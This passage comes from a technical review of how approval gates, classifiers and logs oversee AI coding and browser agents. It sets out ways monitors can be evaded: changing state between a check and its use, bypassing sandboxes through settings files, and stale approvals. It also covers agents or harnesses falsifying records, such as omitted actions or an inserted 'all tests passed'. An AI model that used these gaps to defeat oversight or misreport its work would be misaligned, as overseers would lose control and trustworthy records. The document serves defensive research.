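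The formula doesn't bound the risk from someone who chooses when to make the change. In one of the systems that Watson attacked, the interval between the two readings was often only a few millionths of a second. If changes came at random once a minute, the chance of one falling in that interval would be below one in ten million, but Watson succeeded every time. A faster review therefore protects well against accidental changes but may do almost nothing to stop an attacker who can tell when the review happens.

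### Agents that act on old information

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of these races in agents built on language models. Lilienthal and Hong built their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, an existing test in which agents use simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools. They removed the tasks about prompt injection and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66.

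They then read the correct sequence of tool calls for each task by hand. They labelled a task vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed that it hadn't changed. By this standard, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. This measures how often ordinary office work includes a gap between check and use, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

They tested three countermeasures, using GPT-4o as the agent's model.

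| Countermeasure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans with a gap | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring the sequence of calls | A model labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and a program halts the agent when it is about to complete such a pair | Caught 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's real plans |
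| Fusing tools | One combined tool does the check and the use, without returning to the model in between | The gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks |

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. If these percentages are out of all 66 tasks, the number of vulnerable runs fell from about eight to five, which is too small a difference to rely on. The paper doesn't reconcile the 12% with the 55 vulnerable plans.

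Fusing tools looks the most useful of the three, because nearly all of the gap was time the model spent thinking. But unless the fused tool also locks the calendar, someone else can still edit it during the remaining 0.07 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the monitor's weak results to the fact that it judged pairs of tools from their descriptions alone, whereas the researchers had also looked at what the user wanted.

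Coding agents have a similar gap between reading a file and writing it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested what happens when the file changes in between, both with the agents' own file tools and with shell commands. Only Claude Code's own file tools detected the change.

### Ten browser agents

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use a web browser. An agent looks at a page, spends several seconds deciding what to do, and then clicks. The page can change during those seconds, for instance if an advertisement loads over the link the agent meant to click.

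The researchers built nine web pages that change on a fixed schedule and added five cases from real websites. Some changes moved or covered a button. Others altered a value, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 when the user's limit was $600. The rest made something expire, such as a one-time password.

All ten open-source agents failed on at least one type, and seven failed in all 14 cases. The other three resisted layout changes because they click on a particular page element, so they press the right button or none. The rest click on a screen position and press whatever is there now. This is much like the difference between a file descriptor and a path name. Referring to the right element didn't help when its meaning changed, though, and all ten agents failed every case with altered values or expiring passwords.

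A few of these failures are mild. In two of the real-website cases, the agent only has to report the current price of a share or of bitcoin, and it fails if its figure is a few seconds old.

Jiang and colleagues propose watching the page while the agent is thinking and checking for changes just before it acts. If anything relevant has changed, the program cancels the action and alerts the user. They added this check to one of the agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed every case without the check and none with it. Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

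The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, while the model's reasoning usually takes 5 to 15 seconds. Unnecessary interruptions are probably a bigger problem than the delay. Many pages constantly refresh their advertisements, and the researchers acknowledge that this can trigger the alarm, but they don't measure how often. Their score also counts errors avoided, not tasks completed, so an agent that stops at every change would get a perfect score.

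About 0.13 seconds remained between the final check and the click. To estimate an attacker's chance of exploiting this gap, the researchers assumed that the agent's thinking time is equally likely to take any value between a and b seconds, and that the attacker schedules one change to the page. The attacker's best chance of hitting a gap of w seconds is then w/(b − a), as long as w is smaller than b − a. For thinking times between 10 and 15 seconds, this gives 2.6%. In real trials, the attack worked 2 times in 1,000 with a fixed schedule and 3 times in 1,000 with a random one.

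These rates are low, but they apply to each attempt. An attacker with a 0.2% chance per attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 350 attempts. The defence also depends on the delay being unpredictable. As b − a shrinks, the delay becomes easier to predict and the attacker's chance of success rises towards certainty.

### Checking at the moment of the write

Even a last-minute check leaves a gap if the program checks and then acts. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much this gap matters for agents that manage computer systems. They ran sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role, against a real database while a second program made changes.

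In the main test, the second program always acted between the check and the write, so checking the database again just before a separate write was no better than not checking. Both methods produced unsafe results in 45.5% of cases, which were all the cases the researchers had made hazardous. When the database did the check and the write as a single operation, no hazard that the check covered produced an unsafe result.

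The researchers also compared conditions that such a combined check could test. Suppose an agent has seen that a dataset passed validation and wants to publish it. Someone then adds a note for the auditors, which changes the dataset's version number but not whether it is fit to publish. A check that the version is unchanged would block the agent unnecessarily, while a check that the dataset is still valid would let it proceed.

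| What the combined check requires | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The version of this item is unchanged | 80% | 38.1% |
| The conditions that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

The last kind of check is the most convenient, but it covers only the conditions someone thought to write down. The researchers tried five hazards outside those conditions, and the check missed all five. Someone designing a monitor faces the same choice. Refusing whenever anything has changed is safer if the agent might be hostile, because nobody can list every change such an agent might make. In a busy project where changes are accidental, that rule would probably block so much that developers would turn the monitor off.

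To check that a version is unchanged, the database needs the number of the version the agent saw. When the researchers took this number from the agent's own request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. When the surrounding program supplied it from its own record of what it had shown the agent, none did. The models were small, and some often wrote down the wrong number by mistake. Phi-4-mini did so in 43.7% of its requests. Sometimes the wrong number matched the version that the intervening change had just created, so the check passed.

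### From misled agents to misled monitors

Researchers have done little on these races, and most of their work is about agents that act on old information. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey from July, sorts 39 papers into 17 categories and finds only two about these races, *Mind the Gap* and *Atomicity for Agents*. Rashidi says the search wasn't exhaustive, and it did miss some work. The study of desktop agents had appeared in April, and Zheng and colleagues cite more than a dozen related systems.

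Rashidi argues that the underlying mistake is more common than the two papers suggest, because many systems check something once and never check it again. An agent may check an outside tool's description when it first connects and rely on that description in every later call. A permission for one subtask may remain valid after the subtask ends. An approval can also remain in force after the state it was based on has changed. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), for example, a delayed write still had its approval when it overwrote a newer version of a file.

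One flaw in the survey did involve human oversight. Early versions of Claude Code could run code from an untrusted project before the user had said whether to trust it, so the use could happen before the check. Version 1.0.111 fixed this.

*Mind the Gap* and *Atomicity for Agents* both concern outside changes that mislead an agent. In oversight, a monitor checks the state, the harness or a release program uses it, and the agent itself may change it. The three conditions apply whichever component plays each part, so the theory carries over with little difficulty. The finding that a separate check shortly before the use leaves a gap also carries over, because it depends on the order of operations rather than on what does the checking.

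None of these studies measured how often an agent changes something, by accident or on purpose, after a monitor checks it and before it is used, so their rates don't apply to that case. The 12% and 8% are for office tasks, and the browser agents failed on pages that the researchers designed to change at the wrong moment.

The closest evidence about misled monitors long predates AI agents. In Watson's experiments, the supervised program itself changed the state after the monitor had checked it, and this reliably defeated the monitor. But Watson was an expert who wrote ordinary programs specifically to do this, so we can only infer that a capable agent could do the same to a monitor with the same flaw. That inference seems fairly safe, given how well current models find and exploit other software flaws, but the experiments don't show how often an agent would try.

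Jiang and colleagues consider the remaining 0.13 seconds hard to exploit, partly because a hostile website can't tell when the agent will finish thinking. An agent that asks for approval would have an advantage over the website, because it knows when it asked and could learn over many requests roughly how long the answer takes.

The people who build monitors also have an advantage, probably a larger one. A harness can stop all of the agent's processes during a check, whereas no browser lets an outside program freeze a web page. Alternatively, the harness can give the monitor a fixed copy to check and then use that same copy. It can also keep its own record of which version the monitor approved, so it never has to rely on the agent for that information. Colleagues or other agents with write access to the same files can still change them while the agent is stopped, so the calculation with r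 and d still applies to them.

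## Approval gates: what the reviewer sees and what then runs

### One command on its way through a gate

Suppose the agent that fixed the date function next proposes to run a project script that rebuilds the test data. The reviewer sees a description of the command, and if the reviewer approves it, the harness runs the command. The approval is useful only if it applies to what actually runs, and it can stop applying at any of these steps.

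The proposal is a line of text, but its effect depends on things outside that line, such as the script's contents, the folder the harness runs it in, the database it connects to and the environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. If the script reads the database name from an environment variable, a line that rebuilds the test data today could wipe a customer database tomorrow.

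The reviewer judges a description of a command. The harness has to produce that description from the command it is about to run, because the agent's own summary may leave something out. If the description doesn't show what the command would do, the safest decision is to reject the command. In an example from *Permission modes*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code manual, the classifier blocks a forced deletion whose target is a variable with no value anywhere in the text it sees. The agent can try again with the actual path written out.

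A verdict also depends on the rules in force when the reviewer gives it. If the developer switches Claude Code to another permission mode during a check, the harness discards the verdict unless the new mode would also have required that check.

Finally, the harness has to run the same command the reviewer judged. Developers can add small programs called hooks, some of which can rewrite a tool call before it runs. If a hook changes a call after Anthropic's server has reviewed it, Claude Code can refuse to run the changed call. An approval should also expire after one use. For example, when a command in Claude Code's sandbox needs the internet, the classifier judges the list of addresses together with the command, and approval opens those addresses only for that command.

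### Which actions reach the classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions in place of the developer. Most actions never reach it. Tools that only read or search run without review, as do edits to files inside the project and anything the developer has already allowed by a rule. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and the creation of helper agents.

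The developer's own rules could easily defeat this arrangement. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier.

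Narrow rules stay in force, so a rule that allows the project's test command might also allow an option or script path that the rule's author never considered. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends these narrow rules too, but it adds a short wait to each command.

Unreviewed edits are a subtler problem because a harmless-looking change to a file can do damage later, when something runs the file. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs. The classifier can do this because its input includes the tool call that wrote the script. A script that a colleague wrote last year isn't in that input, so the classifier may have to judge it by little more than its name.

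### Two passes over each action

The classifier first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block, the same model looks at the same input again and reasons before it decides. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one adds little cost overall. Anthropic published these results when it introduced auto mode:

| Test set | What it measures | Quick check alone | Both checks |
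|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. That is probably the right tradeoff for a product, since developers would soon turn off a gate that blocked one harmless action in twelve.

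If errors were independent and 0.4% of harmless actions were mistakenly blocked, the chance of at least one mistaken block in 100 harmless actions would be 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. The session therefore continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed, and the developer takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. In unattended runs, Claude Code originally stopped when it reached either limit. According to the current manual, it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

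This design gives an agent several attempts at an imperfect gate, so the risk depends on the number of attempts as well as the miss rate. If the gate misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three dangerous attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The true figure is probably lower, because similar actions tend to get similar verdicts.

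The 17% is uncertain. It represents about nine misses in 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. The test also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, whereas the default is now Sonnet 5.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but no rewording it tried helped more than it hurt. Under the current manual, a user's approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers only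 one action.

If the user says "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block. But it rereads the conversation for each check, so the prohibition can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any prohibition that has to hold.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose, which might mislead it. It doesn't receive tool results either, because planted instructions usually enter a session through them.

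Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website for validation, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier never sees the file, but it can still block the action because the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords anywhere. A separate program also scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like a planted instruction. An attacker therefore has to evade the scan and then get the agent to propose an action that looks reasonable to the classifier, which hasn't seen the attacker's text.

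The drawback, which Anthropic admits, is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. In one incident, a user told the agent to cancel "my job" on a computing cluster. The agent searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier can't determine from the tool call alone whether the agent found the job's identifier in a search or made it up. Auto mode is designed to block the deletion because the job might belong to someone else, so a user sometimes has to name a job the agent had identified correctly.

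Anthropic has since had the harness supply a few facts to the classifier. Before running a command that would discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and shows the classifier the result. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public. The agent can't misreport either fact, because neither passes through it.

Extra context seems to help the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Apollo had withheld, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

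### People and the classifier compared

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts when Anthropic introduced auto mode, and 97% by August 2026. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve. But many probably reject a plan because they want something different, not because it looks dangerous.

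Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers measured attention more directly. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment, and they knew they were under evaluation but not for what. The vendor changed only the text of one prompt, so the dangerous command would never have run. Anthropic's published counts for the testers and for auto mode on the same commands imply the following breakdown:

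| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so a developer clicking through prompts would have added very little as a second check after the classifier.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but some of it would appear even without fatigue, because people who approve without reading get through more prompts.

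The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored best. Auto mode's low rate of mistaken blocks suggests that it doesn't just block everything, but that rate comes from a separate test of an earlier version.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because developers could choose between manual approval and auto mode, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

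Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence that the gate works, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without one. The same test gives better evidence for OpenAI's gate. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time under Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated.

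For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves. Given how the testers did, this probably works only if reviews are rare enough for people to take each one seriously.

### Settings within the agent's reach

Even a reliable gate will approve the wrong things if the agent can change the gate's rules. Anthropic points out that the harness enforces Claude Code's permission rules and that nothing in the model's instructions can alter them. But the rules are stored in files, and agents can edit files.

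MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws that cites Anthropic's advisory, reports that Claude Code's sandbox failed to protect a settings file if the file was missing at start-up. Code inside the sandbox could create the file, and the file's contents would take effect outside the sandbox when Claude Code restarted. Version 2.1.2 fixed this. In general, a sandbox has to protect the place where a settings file would go as well as the file itself.

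Claude Code now has a list of protected locations, including its own configuration and the project's version history. In auto mode, the classifier checks any attempt to write to these locations, even if the developer has a rule that allows it. The classifier also ignores exceptions to its rules that are defined in the project's own settings files, since a downloaded project or a build step could otherwise grant itself permissions.

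The separation is incomplete because the classifier reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that often sits in the project, so anyone who can edit that file has some influence over the verdicts. A developer's personal exceptions can also override some of the organisation's block rules for the classifier. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the organisation's managed settings, which the harness applies before it calls the classifier.

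### Approvals that outlast what someone approved

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a flaw in its approval process in 2025. Cursor connects its agent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and a configuration file in the project can specify which tools to start. The developer approved each entry once. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), citing Cursor's advisory, reports that the approval stayed valid after someone changed the entry. Anyone with write access to a shared project could therefore replace a colleague's approved tool without changing the gate's rules, and Cursor wouldn't ask for approval again.

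In this check-to-use race, months can pass between the check and the use. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3 by requiring a new approval every time an entry changes, according to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025). A US government assessment from August 2025 listed no known exploitation. The fix gives the developer a chance to notice the change, but the developer can still approve the new entry without reading it.

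### Binding an approval to what will run

The more general remedy is to attach each approval to the exact thing the reviewer approved. For files, a harness can use a digest, a short value computed from the contents that will almost certainly differ if anyone changes them. When the reviewer says yes to the test-data script, the harness could store

A = (arguments, working folder, session, H(environment), H(script))

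where H is the function that computes the digest. Just before execution it computes the same list again, A′, from what it is about to run. It proceeds only if A′ = A.

OpenClaw, the general-purpose assistant that Pirch and colleagues attacked, added most of the items on this list through a series of fixes in early 2026. One fixed a flaw listed as *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. In certain uncommon setups, someone could reuse an approved request with different environment variables. OpenClaw now ties the approval to the arguments, the working folder, the agent and session, and a digest of the environment.

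Because of another flaw, when one program started another, OpenClaw showed the operator a simplified version of the command but ran the full one. According to OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp*, OpenClaw now ties the approval to the exact arguments it will execute and shows the simplified text only as a secondary preview.

Approval of scripts took longer to fix. A script could change after approval while the command that ran it stayed the same, according to an entry in GitLab's advisory database. OpenClaw's first repair, on March 7, tied the approval to the script's contents but covered only shell scripts and a few other languages. A day later its maintainers found that it missed two programs that run JavaScript, and they completed the repair on March 9. Lists of special cases often have gaps like this, and Hardy made much the same objection to checks on file names.

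OpenClaw's manual page *Exec approvals* says that the program refuses to run a script that has changed since approval, but describes this protection as best-effort. OpenClaw tries to tie the approval to one file, but a script may load many others. A digest of the script also doesn't cover the database the script will modify. The harness should run the same copy it checked, because if it opens the file again by name, the file could have changed since the check.

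Exact approvals also increase the number of reviews, because even a harmless change requires a new approval. With a human reviewer, this adds to the fatigue that made the testers unreliable. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length, so exact approvals are probably more practical when the reviewer is a model.

### When another agent's instruction looks like the user's

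The command that runs can be exactly the one the reviewer approved and still stem from the wrong person's request, because a helper agent receives its parent agent's instructions as if they came from the user. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the parent hands it over.

According to Anthropic, a helper also inherits auto mode from its parent, and its own definition can't select a more permissive mode. Each of the helper's actions is then checked against the same rules as the parent's.

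When the helper finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its report, since the helper may have read planted instructions. If the classifier finds a problem, the parent agent still receives the report, with a warning at the top. This preserves useful work that the classifier flagged by mistake, but the parent must then decide how much of the report to believe, and misleading text can persuade it too.

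The check at the start is also limited, because if the classifier approves a vague instruction from the parent, the helper's later actions only have to meet a vague standard. Showing the helper's classifier the developer's original words, clearly separated from the parent's instruction, would give it a better standard for judging those actions.

### Confirmations in the agent's own interface

Everything so far assumes that the harness accurately reports the reviewer's answer. A bank or payroll service that receives an agent's request cannot check this. A message reporting that the user clicked "approve" could come from a faulty harness or from an agent that has gained control of one.

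*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft builds on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. An authorisation server issues the program a token, and the service checks the token before it does anything. In the draft, "agent" means the software around the language model, roughly what this account calls the harness, and the model must never have access to the credentials.

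The draft allows an agent's interface to ask the user for confirmation, but such exchanges "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The software has to tie the confirmation to a grant from the authorisation server that others can verify. One way to do this is with CIBA, an existing protocol in which the server contacts the user through a separate channel, such as a phone app, and issues the token if the user agrees there. An agent that controls its own interface could fake a click but couldn't use it to obtain a token.

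Kasselman and colleagues also recommend tokens tied to a single transaction inside a service made of many smaller programs. A token for one payment could not authorize another, or the same payment with a larger amount. This applies the idea behind OpenClaw's fixes to a request that passes between machines.

These measures protect only services that check tokens. A shell command that deletes local files needs no token, so the harness or the operating system has to control it. Even with a separate channel, the user may approve something other than what the service will do if the text on their phone comes from the agent.

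The draft is still in progress. The IETF's working group on the identity of software workloads has adopted it, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims has replaced the July 2026 version by Kasselman and colleagues. In the July version, they acknowledge that CIBA is a poor fit for approvals in the middle of a task, because only the requesting program can start the exchange. Minutes from a June meeting (IETF, 2026) record a debate over whether the application should handle such approvals instead. The application would still have to give the service evidence it can verify, or the service would again have to trust a reported click.

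## Logs and transcripts: who writes the record

In most agent systems, a reviewer who reads the transcript of a finished run has only the harness's account of what happened, much as a bank that receives a reported click has only the report.

### How a run becomes a record

While the agent works on the date function, the harness passes messages between the model and its tools and records them. If the harness acts on a reply but doesn't save it, the files change with no record of why.

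A record can go wrong by omission, alteration or invention. The harness might leave out the edit that loosened the test, record a failing test run as a pass, or add a test run that never happened. If the record is in the agent's trust domain, the agent can do any of these itself.

A harness can also leave things out by accident. SWE-agent, a harness that researchers use to test coding agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent 28 times with GPT-5.5 and compared its records with a separate log of everything the model sent. The records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 of the 28 records were missing at least one. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies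 with several calls, 14 included an option that SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained.

SWE-agent never executed the calls it refused, so these records can still be accurate about what happened to the files, but they are less useful for showing what the agent tried to do. If the agent had proposed a forbidden command along with a harmless one, the reviewer would have seen only the single call that followed.

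Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. Gaps are hard to notice because a record with one looks as orderly as a complete record.

### Hash chains

A log is tamper-evident if someone who checks it can detect later changes. The usual method is a hash chain. The logger uses a hash function H, the kind that produces the digest of an approved script, to compute a value for each entry from the entry itself and the value before it:

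h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Suppose a log has five entries and someone edits the third. This changes h(3), and because h(4) depends on h(3), it changes h(4) and h(5) too. A checker who recomputes the chain will find that the stored values no longer match from the third entry onwards.

But someone who can edit the log can usually recompute the stored values too, so the chain is useful only if the checker has something the editor couldn't change, such as a copy of h(5) made before the edit. A digital signature on each value helps unless the editor has the private key, as when the key is on a machine the editor controls or the editor is the logger.

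*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes how to protect a log when an intruder may take over the logging machine at some unknown time. The machine starts with a secret key, A(0), that it shares with a trusted machine. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for each new chain value, then replaces the key with its hash, A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and erases the old key. Hash functions are practically impossible to reverse, so an intruder who finds the current key can't work out the earlier ones or forge the entries they protect. The trusted machine knows A(0), so it can compute every key in turn and check the whole log.

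An intruder can still delete old entries, though the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next receives the log. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it would require something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. No method can protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the compromised machine writes.

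They also say that their scheme is worthwhile only when the machine lacks a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one. With such a connection, the machine can send each entry to the trusted one immediately after writing it. Most agents need a steady connection to their model anyway, so this simpler option should often be practical.

### Merkle trees and untrusted loggers

The scheme assumes that the logging machine can be trusted until someone takes it over. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) treats the logger as untrusted from the start. After each new entry, the logger has to publish a signed commitment, a short value that depends on every entry so far. Auditors can then demand proof that a particular entry is still in the log and that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it.

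Crosby and Wallach use a Merkle tree so that an auditor doesn't have to go through every entry between two commitments, as with an ordinary hash chain. The leaves of the tree are the hashes of the entries, and each node above is the hash of the two below it, so the top hash depends on every entry. To prove that an entry is in the log, the logger supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level, and the auditor recomputes the path to the top. The tree for a log of 80 million entries has 27 levels, and in their prototype a proof for a log of that size took 3 kilobytes, compared with perhaps 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

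These proofs help only if someone asks for them. If the logger knows that no one will audit an entry, it can change that entry without risk. It could also show different auditors different histories, so either the auditors have to compare the commitments they receive, or the logger has to publish them where everyone sees the same ones.

### Which changes each layer detects

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods in a recorder for AI agents. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it. After every 100 entries, the recorder builds a Merkle tree over the batch, with root M(t), and links it to earlier batches by computing R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1)). In a step called anchoring, the full version also posts each R(t) to a public blockchain, where the operator can't change it later.

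The researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. In one test, they made a fork, a second history that begins like the first and then diverges.

| Change to the log | Plain log | With hash chain | With chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
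| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed edits and deletions at one of the ten positions, the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle trees caught these changes because the recorder had already sealed the final batch. An entry in an unfinished batch presumably wouldn't be protected this way.

The middle columns make the chain and the trees look more effective than they are, because the edits in these tests left the later hashes unchanged. Someone who controlled the recorder could recompute all the hashes and produce an internally consistent log. The fork test comes closest to this attack, and only anchoring detected the forks.

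Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent produces one entry a second, up to 100 seconds of the log are unanchored at any time, and an intruder could rewrite that part. A blockchain is unnecessary if everyone involved already trusts the same outsider. A timestamping service, which signs a value together with the time it received it, might work just as well.

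### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

All these methods protect integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the logger wrote them. This is separate from completeness, which means that every event has an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder can't protect an event that never reaches it.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrate the difference with an invented case. A firm has an agent that summarises documents and emails them, and the firm says that a person approves every external email. The researchers narrow this to a checkable claim that, in March 2026, the agent emailed attachments outside the firm only under grants that a person had approved beforehand and that named the recipient and the attachment. Three records are relevant to this claim. The agent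 writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway that every external email must pass through records the deliveries.

The hash chain and signatures in the agent's log all verify. But the log contains only three external emails with attachments, while the gateway recorded four from the agent's account.

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Nobody outside the firm had kept an earlier chain value, so someone may also have removed the entry and rebuilt the chain. Although the server has no grant for the fourth email, Zhao and colleagues class it as undecidable because the gateway's record doesn't show that the agent sent it. If the gateway had also recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could probably have determined whether the agent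 sent the fourth.

### Why a self-written log can't show that every action complied

Zhao and colleagues also prove a general result about the rules an auditor can use to classify a claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable from the available records. A rule is sound if it never classifies a false claim as supported or a true claim as contradicted.

Suppose two possible histories of March would leave exactly the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. The rule's output depends only on the records, so it must be the same for both histories. Either definite output would be wrong for one of them, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

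Now suppose the rule uses only the agent's own log, and every email in it complied. In one history, the log is complete and the claim is true. In another, the agent also sent one unapproved email and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so the rule can't classify the claim as supported. The same reasoning applies to any claim that every action complied with a policy, if the only evidence is a log that the agent alone writes.

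Better cryptography doesn't solve this problem. The signatures and the chain remain valid without the missing email because it was never part of them. Anchoring the log with an outsider doesn't help either, since the outsider would hold a commitment only to the entries the agent chose to write.

A claim that the agent sent no email without a grant is easier to contradict than to support. One email that the agent definitely sent contradicts it if the server's list of grants is complete and contains none for that email. Supporting the claim requires independent records that would reveal any violation. The proof doesn't establish when such records are sufficient, and they wouldn't be if the agent could bypass the gateway. Zhao and colleagues also assume that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them.

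The argument sets a high standard because it requires ruling out any chance of error. A firm that had often compared its agent's log with the gateway's and never found a discrepancy would have fairly good evidence that the agent's log was complete. That evidence would come from the comparisons, so a firm that had only ever had the agent's log would lack it.

### What agent frameworks keep

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three frameworks kept a log to which they only added entries, and one of these logs included a checksum, but each framework wrote its own log. The other thirteen kept no such log.

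A language model did this audit and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A second model, from another company, also found no such record and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. People then judged the one disputed case without seeing the models' verdicts and reached the same verdict as the first model. The audit leaves out Claude Code, whose source isn't public.

The researchers then gave aider, one of the sixteen, a hash chain over its own record and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a sentence, attributed to the model, saying that all tests had passed. The chain verified on all 28 records, as expected, because nobody changed them after aider wrote them.

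### What readers notice

A careful reader might still spot a false record. Dai and colleagues tested this by copying 115 records of coding runs and removing, rewriting or adding one entry in each copy. Three language models read the originals and the altered copies in separate sessions. Each copy was also judged by three people from a pool of twenty.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged |
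|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% |

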